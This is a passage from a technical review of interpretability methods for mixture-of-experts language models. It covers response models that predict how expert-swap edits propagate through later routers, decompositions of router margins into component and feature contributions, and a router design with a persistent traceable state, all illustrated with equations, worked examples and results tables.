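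Xu and colleagues then use derivatives to calculate the effect of slightly raising an expert's gate weight. The matrix $H_{\ell m}$ holds the effect of each expert in layer $m$ on each router score in a later layer $\ell$, per unit of gate weight. The vector $R_\ell$ holds the effect of each expert in layer $\ell$ on the logit difference. Both include effects through all the smooth routes in the rest of the model, such as attention, the shared expert and the gate weights of the chosen experts. They call these quantities a response model, which can be reused for any number of edits to the same prompt.

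### Passing an edit through the routers

Let $s_\ell$ be the original router scores in layer $\ell$ and $d_\ell$ the predicted change in them. The function $g_\ell$ turns scores into gate weights, with zeros for idle experts, and $g_\ell^I$ does the same under the edit $I$. In an edited layer, $g_\ell^I$ uses the experts that the researcher assigned. In other layers it applies the real top-k rule. The calculation goes through the layers in order:

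$$r_\ell = g_\ell^I(s_\ell + d_\ell) - g_\ell(s_\ell) - L_\ell d_\ell, \qquad d_\ell = \sum_{m<\ell} H_{\ell m}\,r_m, \qquad S(I) = \sum_\ell R_\ell\,r_\ell.$$

The matrix $L_\ell$ contains the derivatives of the original gate weights with respect to the scores, so $L_\ell d_\ell$ is the change in gate weights that a gradient would predict. The remainder $r_\ell$ is the actual change minus this prediction. It alters the scores of later routers, which may then select other experts and produce further remainders. The sum $S(I)$ is the response model's estimate of the change in the logit difference.

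Subtracting $L_\ell d_\ell$ prevents double counting. The derivatives in $H$ and $R$ already include the smooth response of later gate weights to an earlier change, so adding the whole change in those weights would count that response twice.

Xu and colleagues evaluate the model twice for each edit. In the first evaluation, $S_{\text{nat}}$, the unedited layers can switch experts. In the second, $S_{\text{fix}}$, those layers keep their original expert sets, though their gate weights still change. The difference estimates the effect of letting later layers switch experts.

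In Gemma 4, the effective weights $\nu$ replace the ordinary gate weights, so the calculation includes a new expert's effect on the divisor.

### An invented edit followed through two routers

In this example with made-up numbers, three MoE layers, A, B and C, each run two of three experts with renormalised softmax weights. The edit replaces expert 2 with expert 3 in layer A. Their scores are almost equal, so either gets a weight of 0.40 when paired with expert 1. At full weight, expert 2 would add 1 to the logit difference and expert 3 would add 2, so the swap adds 0.40 × (2 − 1) = 0.40.

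Layer B originally has router scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, which give the first two experts weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The swap in layer A lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the third by 0.2, so the scores become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. Expert 3 now has a higher score than expert 2, and the new weights are 0.57, 0 and 0.43.

The gradient in layer B instead predicts that 0.09 of the weight will move from expert 1 to expert 2, because expert 1's score falls. Subtracting this prediction from the actual changes leaves remainders of −0.03, −0.40 and +0.43 for experts 1, 2 and 3. If, at full weight, expert 2 adds 0.5 to the logit difference, expert 3 subtracts 0.5 and expert 1 adds nothing, the remainders change it by −0.41. Part of this cancels a small gain that the derivatives in layer A had included for expert 2, which is no longer in the top-k set.

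In layer C, experts 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The swap in layer A raises expert 3's score by 0.10, which is not enough to select it. The switch in layer B raises the score by another 0.17, to 0.37, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. If expert 2 adds 1 at full weight, expert 3 adds 1.5 and expert 1 again adds nothing, this second switch adds 0.20.

| Layer | Original weights | Weights with sets free | Weights with sets fixed | Contribution, sets free | Contribution, sets fixed |
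|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (edited) | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.69, 0.31, 0 | 0.57, 0, 0.43 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.63, 0, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | | +0.19 | +0.40 |

When the expert sets are fixed, the gradient predicts the shift of weight in layer B almost exactly, so the remainder is close to zero. The estimated effect of the switches is therefore 0.19 − 0.40 = −0.21.

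### Combining the response model with second derivatives

The complete predictor adds this difference to the one-step second-order prediction:

$$\hat{\Delta}(I) = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{second-order}}(I) + S_{\text{nat}}(I) - S_{\text{fix}}(I).$$

Suppose curvature in the rest of the model raises the first-order prediction of 0.40 to a second-order prediction of 0.43. The final estimate is then 0.43 − 0.21 = 0.22. Adding $S_{\text{nat}}$ without subtracting $S_{\text{fix}}$ would count the edit's direct effect of 0.40 twice.

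Xu and colleagues gave the correction its full strength on every question and did not fit it to measured effects. The error splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} - \hat{\Delta} = \big(\Delta_{\text{fix}} - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{second-order}}\big) + \big[(\Delta_{\text{nat}} - \Delta_{\text{fix}}) - (S_{\text{nat}} - S_{\text{fix}})\big].$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{fix}}$ are the true effects with natural routing and with fixed sets in the unedited layers. The first bracket is the error in predicting the smooth response, and the second is the error in predicting what switching adds.

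The second error remains because only the step from scores to gate weights is exact. The response model uses each expert's output on the original input, although an expert in a later layer would receive an altered one. It also uses derivatives from the original run to estimate how changes in one layer affect later layers, and these estimates become less accurate as the changes grow. A small error in a score matters most when two experts are nearly tied, since it can make the response model predict a switch that doesn't happen or miss one that does.

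### Accuracy on 158 questions

The main test used 158 multiple-choice questions per model, with 13 edits per question. Nine edits replaced a single expert, and four replaced experts in two or three layers at once. The baseline was the five-step second-order prediction. The table gives average errors in logits and the average size of the true effects.

| Model and questions | Average effect | Baseline error | Predictor error | Reduction | Questions with lower error |
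|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.122 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 60% | 51 of 56 |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 63% | 44 of 52 |
| Qwen3.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.077 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 62% | 49 of 50 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.300 | 0.114 | 0.060 | 47% | 50 of 56 |
| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.226 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 43% | 45 of 52 |
| Gemma 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.276 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 22% | 36 of 50 |

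The predictor's error is between 16 and 20 per cent of the average effect in all six rows. The error reductions are smaller on Gemma mainly because the baseline was better there, with errors of 24 to 38 per cent of the average effect compared with 43 to 51 per cent on Qwen. The reduction on Gemma for Humanity's Last Exam is the least certain, at 0.015 logits with a standard error of 0.009.

The two parts of the predictor correct different errors. On the MMLU-Pro questions, $S_{\text{nat}}$ alone had an error of 0.032 on Qwen and 0.087 on Gemma, and the complete predictor lowered these to 0.025 and 0.060. With fixed sets, the response model did about as well as first-order attribution patching, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the switches. Curvature matters more on Gemma, where $S_{\text{nat}}$ alone was worse than the baseline on Humanity's Last Exam, with an error of 0.075 against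 0.065.

### Finding the largest effects

On the 24 questions that Xu and colleagues also ran with fixed expert sets, each method had to pick the five combined replacements with the largest effects out of 32. Random picks would find 16 per cent of those five on average.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order attribution patching | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Five-step second-order prediction | 63.3% | 78.3% |
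| Response model alone ($S_{\text{nat}}$) | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Complete predictor | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Sum of measured single replacements | 69.2% | 76.7% |

The complete predictor found 15.8 percentage points more of the top five edits than the five-step baseline on Qwen, with a standard error of 6.5. On Gemma the gain was 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is too uncertain to show that the predictor ranks edits better than the baseline there. A retrospective comparison on all 158 questions is more favourable to the predictor, but its task of choosing five of 13 edits is easier, because random picks would find 38 per cent of the top five. On Gemma, the predictor gained 11.8 points for MMLU-Pro (standard error 1.9), 11.5 for SuperGPQA (2.6) and 4.0 for Humanity's Last Exam (2.1).

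Missing one of the top five edits matters little if the method picks another with nearly the same effect. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the total size of the selected edits' effects with the largest total that any five edits could reach. The baseline reached 84.3 per cent of that maximum on Qwen and 93.5 per cent on Gemma, and the complete predictor reached 93.1 and 97.5 per cent.

For the last row of the table, Xu and colleagues ran the model once for each single replacement and added the measured effects to predict the combinations. Each measurement includes the switches that its own replacement causes, but adding the effects assumes that the replacements don't interact. For example, two replacements might each raise an idle expert's score too little to bring it into the set, but together raise it enough. The complete predictor found 10.0 points more of the top five than these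 sums did on Qwen (standard error 5.2) and 6.7 points more on Gemma (standard error 2.8).

### Smaller gains in 16-bit arithmetic

People usually run large models at lower precision than the 32-bit arithmetic used in the main experiments. In the earlier bfloat16 measurements, the correction lowered the five-step baseline's error by 6 per cent on Qwen (from 0.128 to 0.120) and by 14 per cent on Gemma (from 0.163 to 0.140). On the same questions in 32-bit arithmetic, it lowered the error by 60 per cent on Qwen and 47 per cent on Gemma.

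Part of the reason may be that rounding alone can switch experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* compared the experts Qwen3-30B-A3B chose when two software systems processed the same text. About 10 per cent of router decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. Such switches depend on arithmetic details that a response model does not include.

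Large logits in bfloat16 are spaced 0.125 apart, which is about the size of the average effect on Qwen's MMLU-Pro questions. If Xu and colleagues read the logits in that format, no predictor could have matched the measured effects closely. They did not report how much of the lost accuracy comes from routing rather than the logits.

### When prediction is worth its cost

For the edits in these experiments, running the model is much faster than predicting the result. Xu and colleagues give the time in seconds for the 32 combined edits to one prompt:

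| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the response model, once per prompt | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| One-step second-order predictions | 44.3 | 10.7 |
| Five-step second-order predictions | 219.7 | 52.4 |
| Running all 32 edits | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The complete predictor needs the computations in the first two rows, so it takes about 112 seconds on Qwen and 80 on Gemma, or 48 and 38 times as long as the direct runs. Several edits to the same prompt could share one response model, but the predictor would still be slower than direct runs. Each edit needs its own second derivative, which alone takes 19 times as long as a direct run on Qwen and 5 times as long on Gemma.

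Computing second derivatives for only some edits would save time. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang corrected only the components that their reliability score flagged, and got 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. The same saving here would cut the time for the second-order predictions to about 12 seconds on Qwen and 3 on Gemma, which is still longer than the direct runs take.

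The response model without second derivatives has a better chance of saving time. If evaluating it took no time once built, it would be faster than direct runs after roughly 900 edits per prompt on Qwen and 1,050 on Gemma. An exhaustive search would need far more edits than that, because each of the three edited layers has 48 possible replacements, which makes 6,912 pairs and 110,592 triples. Running them all on Qwen would take about 2.4 hours per prompt at the measured speed. But the response model alone ranked edits less well than the five-step baseline on Gemma, so a search would still have to check its best candidates with direct runs.

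It would be simpler to measure the 144 single replacements, which would take about ten seconds, add up their effects to rank the combinations, and then run the highest-ranked ones. On the 32 combinations, these sums had a lower average error than the five-step baseline in both models, at 0.048 against 0.055 on Qwen and 0.091 against 0.122 on Gemma. Ranking by the sums also identified slightly more of the top five on Qwen and slightly fewer on Gemma. For replacing whole experts, a researcher would therefore do better with direct runs and their sums than with the complete predictor as it stands.

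Prediction is more useful for small components. Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient-based estimates when a model has too many components to patch one by one, and see little use for them when the components are large and the text is short. A 1,024-token prompt in Qwen3.6 uses about 168 million routed neurons, counting each neuron once for every token it runs on. Patching each of them at the speed of the expert experiments would take about 140 days. It would actually take longer, because those experiments edited only the last token, and an edit to an earlier token also changes the computation for every token after it.

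If the estimates are used only to choose what to patch, a response model could be useful even with rough predictions, as long as it caught important components that would otherwise be overlooked because of a missed expert switch. In principle, the derivatives that link an expert's output to later routers could also link a neuron's output to them. But Xu and colleagues tested only whole experts at the last token, and second derivatives for millions of neurons would take far too much computation.

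Direct runs can also improve the estimates for components that a researcher doesn't patch. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons per layer in dense models. They chose some as a sample spread over large and small estimates, and the rest because they had the largest estimates. They then shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample. In Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

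Zhang and colleagues also learned each attention head's typical error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on other prompts. On a factual task, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent. They project that the correction will save more computation than it takes to learn after 500 to 2,700 prompts where it helps. In one of the other tests, it raised the error by 52 per cent.

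Both corrections depend on many components or prompts sharing the same errors. Expert switches may not produce shared errors, because the jump can be positive or negative and may occur on one prompt but not the next. Zhang and colleagues tested only dense models. Measuring how attribution errors are distributed in an MoE model under natural routing would show whether a few direct runs could replace the response model.

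## Tracing why an expert was chosen

An attribution graph with fixed gates leaves out why the router selected its experts, what the unselected experts would have added, and any influence that acted only by changing which experts were selected. Tracing the router's scores back to earlier components recovers part of this information. It needs no gradient through the top-k choice because the scores are linear in the normalised residual stream.

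### Splitting a router margin

The router reads the residual stream after the attention part of its own block has added its output. At that point the stream is a sum of vectors: the token's embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer so far. If $D$ is the normalisation divisor, $\gamma$ holds the layer's learned constants and $r_i$ is the row of the router matrix for expert $i$, the router margin between a chosen expert $i$ and an idle rival $j$ is

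$$s_i - s_j = \sum_c (r_i - r_j)\cdot\frac{\gamma\odot c}{D},$$

where $c$ runs over the vectors in the sum. Each term is one component's contribution to the margin. Some routers also add a learned bias to each score, as *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes for gpt-oss-20b. The difference between the two biases then joins the sum as a constant that no component produced.

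Suppose an attention head in the same block contributes +0.5 to the margin, the token's embedding contributes +0.2, and an expert in an earlier layer contributes −0.3. The margin is 0.4, so the chosen expert runs. Without the head, the margin would be −0.1 and the rival would run instead. Without the embedding, the margin would be 0.2 and the choice would stay the same.

Removing the head also changes the divisor. If $D$ falls from 4 to 3.2, the margin becomes −0.1 × 4/3.2 = −0.125 instead of −0.1. The rival still wins, because the new divisor rescales all the margins by the same positive factor and so doesn't change the order of the experts. In a router without biases, holding the divisor fixed therefore gives the correct expert set but slightly wrong gate weights. With biases, the expert set can also be wrong. If a bias favoured the chosen expert by 0.11, holding the divisor fixed would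 give a margin of +0.01 after the removal, but the true margin would be −0.015.

The prediction also assumes that the other contributions stay the same. This is true when the removed component is a head in the same block, because its output goes straight to the router. If the component is in an earlier layer, the layers in between also take its output as input, so their contributions change.

The most useful expert to compare with the chosen one is usually the highest-scoring unselected expert, but removing a component can bring a different expert into the top k. To account for this, a researcher can calculate each component's contribution to every expert's score (256 numbers in Qwen3.6), subtract those contributions from the scores and rank the experts again.

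Margins are more informative than single scores because a component can raise a score without affecting the choice. If it adds 2.0 to the chosen expert's score and 1.9 to the rival's, it contributes only 0.1 to the margin. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes shifts shared by all experts by subtracting the average router row from every row, leaving only the directions that can change the scores relative to one another.

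A margin can also be a target in an attribution graph. The backward pass then starts from $r_i - r_j$ instead of a feature's encoder direction, and the edges into the margin come from the same features or neurons as the graph's other edges. Tracing one margin per layer and token on a 100-token prompt in Qwen3.6 would take 4,000 backward passes, so it makes sense to start with narrow margins and experts that contribute a lot to the output.

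### What the router can read

A router with 256 experts reads at most 256 directions of a vector with thousands of entries. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this to split the router's input exactly into a visible part, which lies in those directions, and a blind part, which is perpendicular to all of them. The blind part adds zero to every score, but editing it before normalisation can still affect the gate weights because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

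Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers, to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part in six MoE models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99 per cent accuracy, and probes on the blind part with about 67 per cent. The blind part cannot influence that choice, so it must contain information that correlates with whatever drives the router. A probe that predicts routing from a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature caused the choice, whereas a margin contribution is computed from the router's actual weights.

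The order reversed for the next layer's top expert, which the blind part predicted with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy and the visible part with about 35 per cent. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a hand-off in which experts turn material that the current router does not read into the signal for the next one. Geometry could explain some of it, because two routers that each read a few dozen directions out of thousands would share few of them by chance, and most of what the second router reads would be invisible to the first. In either case, a component that contributes nothing to one layer's margin can decide the next layer's, so a researcher has to trace each layer's margin separately.

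### From the choice to its effect

The margin can be used to explain why an expert was chosen, but it doesn't measure how the choice affected the output. In the example with the attention head, suppose the chosen expert would add 6 to the logit difference at full weight, the rival would add 1, and either would have a gate weight of 0.1 at the tie. The jump formula for an expert switch then gives 0.1 × (1 − 6) = −0.5. If the head's contribution in the fixed-gate graph is 0.2, removing the head should lower the logit difference by about 0.7, more than three times the fixed-gate estimate. If the rival would add 5.8 instead, the jump is only −0.02 and the total fall is 0.22, even though the margin contributions are the same in both cases.

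This suggests a way to join the two calculations. For a component with margin contribution $c$ and fixed-gate credit $A$, and a margin of $m$,

$$\text{effect of removal} \approx -A + \begin{cases} w\,\nabla F\cdot\big(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\big) & \text{if } c > m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the layer's output. The head's contribution of 0.5 exceeds the margin of 0.4, and the switch occurs once 80 per cent of its output is gone. The only new computation inside the layer is the rival's output. The formula leaves out the gradual change in the gate weights, and its gradient misses any switches in later layers, so the final check is to run the model with the rival in place.

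The condition $c > m$ picks out the few components that could change a choice on their own. It misses components that change the choice only when removed together. With contributions of +0.3, +0.3 and −0.2, the margin is 0.4. Removing either of the first two leaves 0.1, but removing both gives −0.2, which changes the choice. When several components jointly cause a switch, credit for it has to be divided among them.

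Xu and colleagues' response model adds up the score changes that each earlier layer causes, so it already contains the quantities needed to divide credit among experts. In the invented edit that passed through layers A, B and C, the swap in A raised expert 3's score in layer C by 0.10 and the switch in B raised it by 0.17. Neither increase alone was enough to select expert 3. Dividing the resulting gain of 0.20 in proportion gives 0.07 to the swap in A and 0.13 to the switch in B. Since the swap in A also caused the switch in B, a researcher asking about the whole edit would credit both shares to the swap in A. The model starts from the replacement of an expert, so extending it to heads, features or neurons would require the derivatives of later router scores with respect to those components.

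Joining the calculations matters because a margin alone is probably a poor guide to an expert's importance, like the routing statistics that Engmann and colleagues tested.

### Contributions to routing in four models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split router scores in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral into contributions from each component, using the original run's divisor for every component, as in the formula above. They then split each attention layer's contribution by head, and each head's by the tokens it attended to. They split each MoE layer's contribution among the experts that ran, with each expert's output multiplied by its gate weight. The same method could be extended to neurons, which they leave for later work.

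The decomposition takes the earlier gate weights and attention weights as given. It can show that an expert in layer 4 pushed the router in layer 10 towards a particular choice, but explaining why the layer 4 expert ran requires a separate decomposition at that layer's router.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measure a component's influence on a layer by the variance of its contributions across all the layer's experts. A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score has zero variance and no influence on the choice. They calculated this on thousands of web passages cut to 32 tokens, leaving out the first token, which behaved differently from the others.

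In OLMoE, the token's embedding strongly influenced the first two routers, then quickly lost influence. Attention had its largest effect on the router in its own block. From the fifth layer on, earlier MoE layers usually had more influence than attention layers. Many attention heads affected routing mostly by lowering experts' scores. The pattern was similar on a set of mathematics problems.

Attention heads that contribute directly to a model's answer can also influence which experts the router chooses. On the name-completion task that other researchers used to test attribution patching, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that OLMoE's name-copying heads influenced the last layer's router more than idle heads did. A fixed-gate graph would include such a head's direct contribution to the answer but omit its effect on which experts ran.

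A few experts influenced routers many layers later. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (layers and experts are numbered from zero) peaked around layer 6 instead of fading steadily. In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 had the highest influence on all the later layers.

To check that variance reflects real changes in ranking, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the contributions of OLMoE's layer 1 experts from later routers' scores, one expert at a time, and measured how many places the selected experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9 moved them far more than removing any other. Across the layer's experts, variance and movement had rank correlations of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.58 at layers 5, 10 and 15. The test is modest because variance and movement both come from the same contributions, and the removal did not affect the rest of the model.

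In a stronger test, they set individual experts' outputs to zero. Zeroing expert 9 removed the lasting influence of both layer 1 and layer 4. Zeroing expert 14 in layer 4 left only a faint trace of layer 1's influence. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that later routers respond strongly only when both run. A single pass of the decomposition would list the two as separate contributors and miss this dependence.

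Variance has a drawback for explaining a particular choice, because it counts experts far from the cutoff as much as those near it. For example, adding 3 to the score of an expert 10 points below the cutoff produces a large variance but doesn't change which experts are selected, while adding 0.2 to the score of an expert 0.1 below the cutoff does change the selection.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the eighth-ranked expert in OLMoE with the ninth, the tenth or the last, and found that the overall map of influence between layers hardly changed. They suggest that the selected experts are partly redundant. But the map averages over many tokens, so it can stay stable even when individual tokens get different experts, as they did after most of the replacements in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4.

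### A router with a persistent state

In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) trained models whose routers have an extra input made for tracing, instead of reconstructing the influences on a router afterwards. This input is a state of 128 numbers for each token. It starts at zero, and only the routers read it. After each MoE layer, a small learned map adds a vector to the state, and the model clips every entry to between −5 and 5.

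Let $z_L$ be the state that the router in layer $L$ reads, $\Delta z_\ell$ the change that layer $\ell$ actually made to it after clipping, and $v_i$ the router's weights on the state for expert $i$. The state's contribution to a margin is then

$$(v_i - v_j)\cdot z_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (v_i - v_j)\cdot \Delta z_\ell.$$

Each term is the contribution of one earlier write to the state. The split doesn't require freezing a divisor, because the state reaches the router without normalisation. The split covers only the state's contribution to the margin, and the rest comes from the ordinary residual stream.

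Javat and Kazakov built MoE models from two small dense ones, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma 3 270M. Each layer has a shared expert and 16 routed experts, two of which run. They trained three copies of every design on about 31 billion tokens. The state added less than 1 per cent to the computation and had little effect on perplexity.

The trained routers relied heavily on the state. Removing the state's input to a router changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6 per cent of decisions in the SmolLM2 family and 69.9 per cent in the Gemma family. Halving that input changed the pair in 29 and 35 per cent of decisions, respectively. The test held the rest of the router's input fixed and did not rerun later layers, so it measures only a router's direct dependence on the state. It does not show that the state explains 87.6 per cent of routing, because removing any large input could change most choices.

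A control model whose state kept only the latest write gave rates of about 72 and 58 per cent, so routers also came to depend on a state without a history. In the persistent version, more than 90 per cent of the state's contributions to the margins, by absolute value, came from writes before the latest one. Four and eight layers ahead, probes that read the persistent state predicted the top expert more accurately than probes that read the control's state, by 19.4 percentage points in the SmolLM2 family and 12.2 in the Gemma family.

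### Exact contributions against measured effects

Javat and Kazakov then compared the recorded contributions with the effects of interventions. For 96 routing decisions per family, they removed each earlier write in turn, reran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the margin between the second-ranked expert (the last one chosen) and the third. They also applied the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues to ordinary MoE models trained in the same way, removing components of the residual stream instead of writes. The table gives the average rank correlation between each score and the measured effects.

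| Model and score | SmolLM2 family | Gemma family |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent state: size of the write | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Persistent state: recorded contribution to the margin | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Persistent state: gradient times write | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary MoE: size of the component | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary MoE: variance of contributions | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary MoE: contribution to the margin | 0.57 | 0.62 |
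| Ordinary MoE: gradient times component | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The upper and lower halves can't be compared, because removing a write is a different intervention from removing a component of the residual stream. The upper half also comes from a single training run, while the lower half averages three runs.

Within each half, gradients ranked the sources best. An exact contribution includes only what a write adds directly to the margin. But the write also affects the routers in between, which changes which experts run and therefore the later writes. If a write adds 0.1 directly and causes a later write to add another 0.6, its recorded contribution is 0.1, but removing it lowers the margin by about 0.7. A gradient includes such indirect effects if they are smooth. It misses expert switches here too, though the ones in this test evidently did not spoil the ranking.

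The decomposition did less well on ordinary models. Ranking components by size alone worked better than ranking them by exact margin contributions in the SmolLM2 family and about as well in the Gemma family. Margin contributions were better than variance at identifying the single most influential component in SmolLM2, succeeding in 21 per cent of decisions against 9 per cent, but the two were almost level in Gemma, at 39 and 38 per cent. Gradients again did best, at 33 per cent in SmolLM2 and 52 per cent in Gemma. Gradients of the margin are therefore the better choice for shortlisting components to test, while the exact decomposition is better suited to explaining how a margin arose in a completed run.

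Writes that influenced a route had little effect on the output. Removing the write with the largest recorded contribution changed the margin by an average of 0.28 in the SmolLM2 family and 0.43 in the Gemma family, but the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was only 0.0016 and 0.016, respectively. The output effects could be larger elsewhere, since these are small models with few alternatives per layer and each intervention removed one write at one token.

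Javat and Kazakov present the design as a complement to tracing after the fact. Given enough training examples, a probe on 128 directions of the ordinary residual stream predicted future experts better than a probe on the state did (83.4 against 81.2 per cent in the SmolLM2 family, and 84.1 against 77.4 per cent in the Gemma family). The ordinary residual stream therefore contains the information too, but with the state, researchers can read it without searching for the right directions. The recorded contributions aren't available for Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4, because a model has to be trained with the state from the start of its MoE training.

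### Tracing attention patterns

Frozen attention leaves a similar gap in the graphs of dense models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed it by decomposing the attention score. Before the softmax, a head's score is the product of a query computed at the attending position and a key computed at the position that it might attend to. If sparse autoencoder features with activations $a_f$ and $a_g$ and decoder directions $d_f$ and $d_g$ describe the residual stream at the two positions, then

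$$\text{score} = \sum_{f,\,g} a_f\,a_g\,\big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\,d_g\big) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the other position.

This filled in the missing step in the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The heads that carried the answer "B" attended to it because of "correct answer" features on that option. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found some heads that attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits and others that attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

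Router scores are simpler to decompose than attention scores. The router's row for an expert acts like a key that is the same on every prompt, so the score is a sum over single features instead of pairs. Neuronpedia's QK tracing, which its page *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes for the small dense model Qwen3-1.7B, lists both the pairs of features and the individual features that contribute most to an attention score. For a router score, the list of individual features would be enough.

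Competition between options is also easier to analyze in a router than in attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute the score for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the positions whose low scores mattered, and the softmax gives every position some weight. A router has a sharp cutoff, so the obvious comparison is with the highest-scoring expert that was not chosen. Subtracting that expert's score from the chosen expert's shows why it was not selected, although a researcher still has to run it to learn its output.

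In their experiments, they had to edit between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to change how it completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it. An edit to a router may likewise cause later routers to choose experts that compensate for it, so tests of a margin explanation should also use natural routing.

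### Features behind a margin

Applying the feature decomposition to a router splits a margin into feature contributions, a bias difference and an error. The error matters more here than in most attribution graphs because margins near the cutoff are small. If the features contribute −0.05 and the error contributes +0.15, the margin is 0.10 and the expert runs, but the features alone would rank the competing expert higher. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports the unexplained part of an attention score alongside the features' contributions, and a margin graph should do the same. Another simple check is to feed the router the autoencoder's reconstruction of its input and see whether it selects the same experts.

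The closest existing work on routers is RouterInterp, in which Lasy and colleagues look for features that drive the choice of each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They use gradients to estimate how removing each feature would affect whether the router selects an expert, and keep the 45 features with the largest estimated effects. Among passages where a feature is active, a language model then compares those where the expert runs with those where it doesn't, and describes when the router picks that expert.

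To test the descriptions, another language model used them to predict whether an expert would run in new passages. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Looking up the words that most often accompany each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, so the descriptions are a clear improvement, though they still miss much of the router's behaviour.

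Such descriptions cover an expert's behaviour across a whole corpus, and an expert's features have little in common. When Lasy and colleagues sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning, the top 20 features for an expert in gpt-oss-20b fell into 11.3 groups on average, where random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert ran on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. An expert's general description therefore doesn't explain why the router picked it on a particular token. A margin attribution for that token could show which of the expert's many triggers was present and how far it put the expert ahead of its rival.
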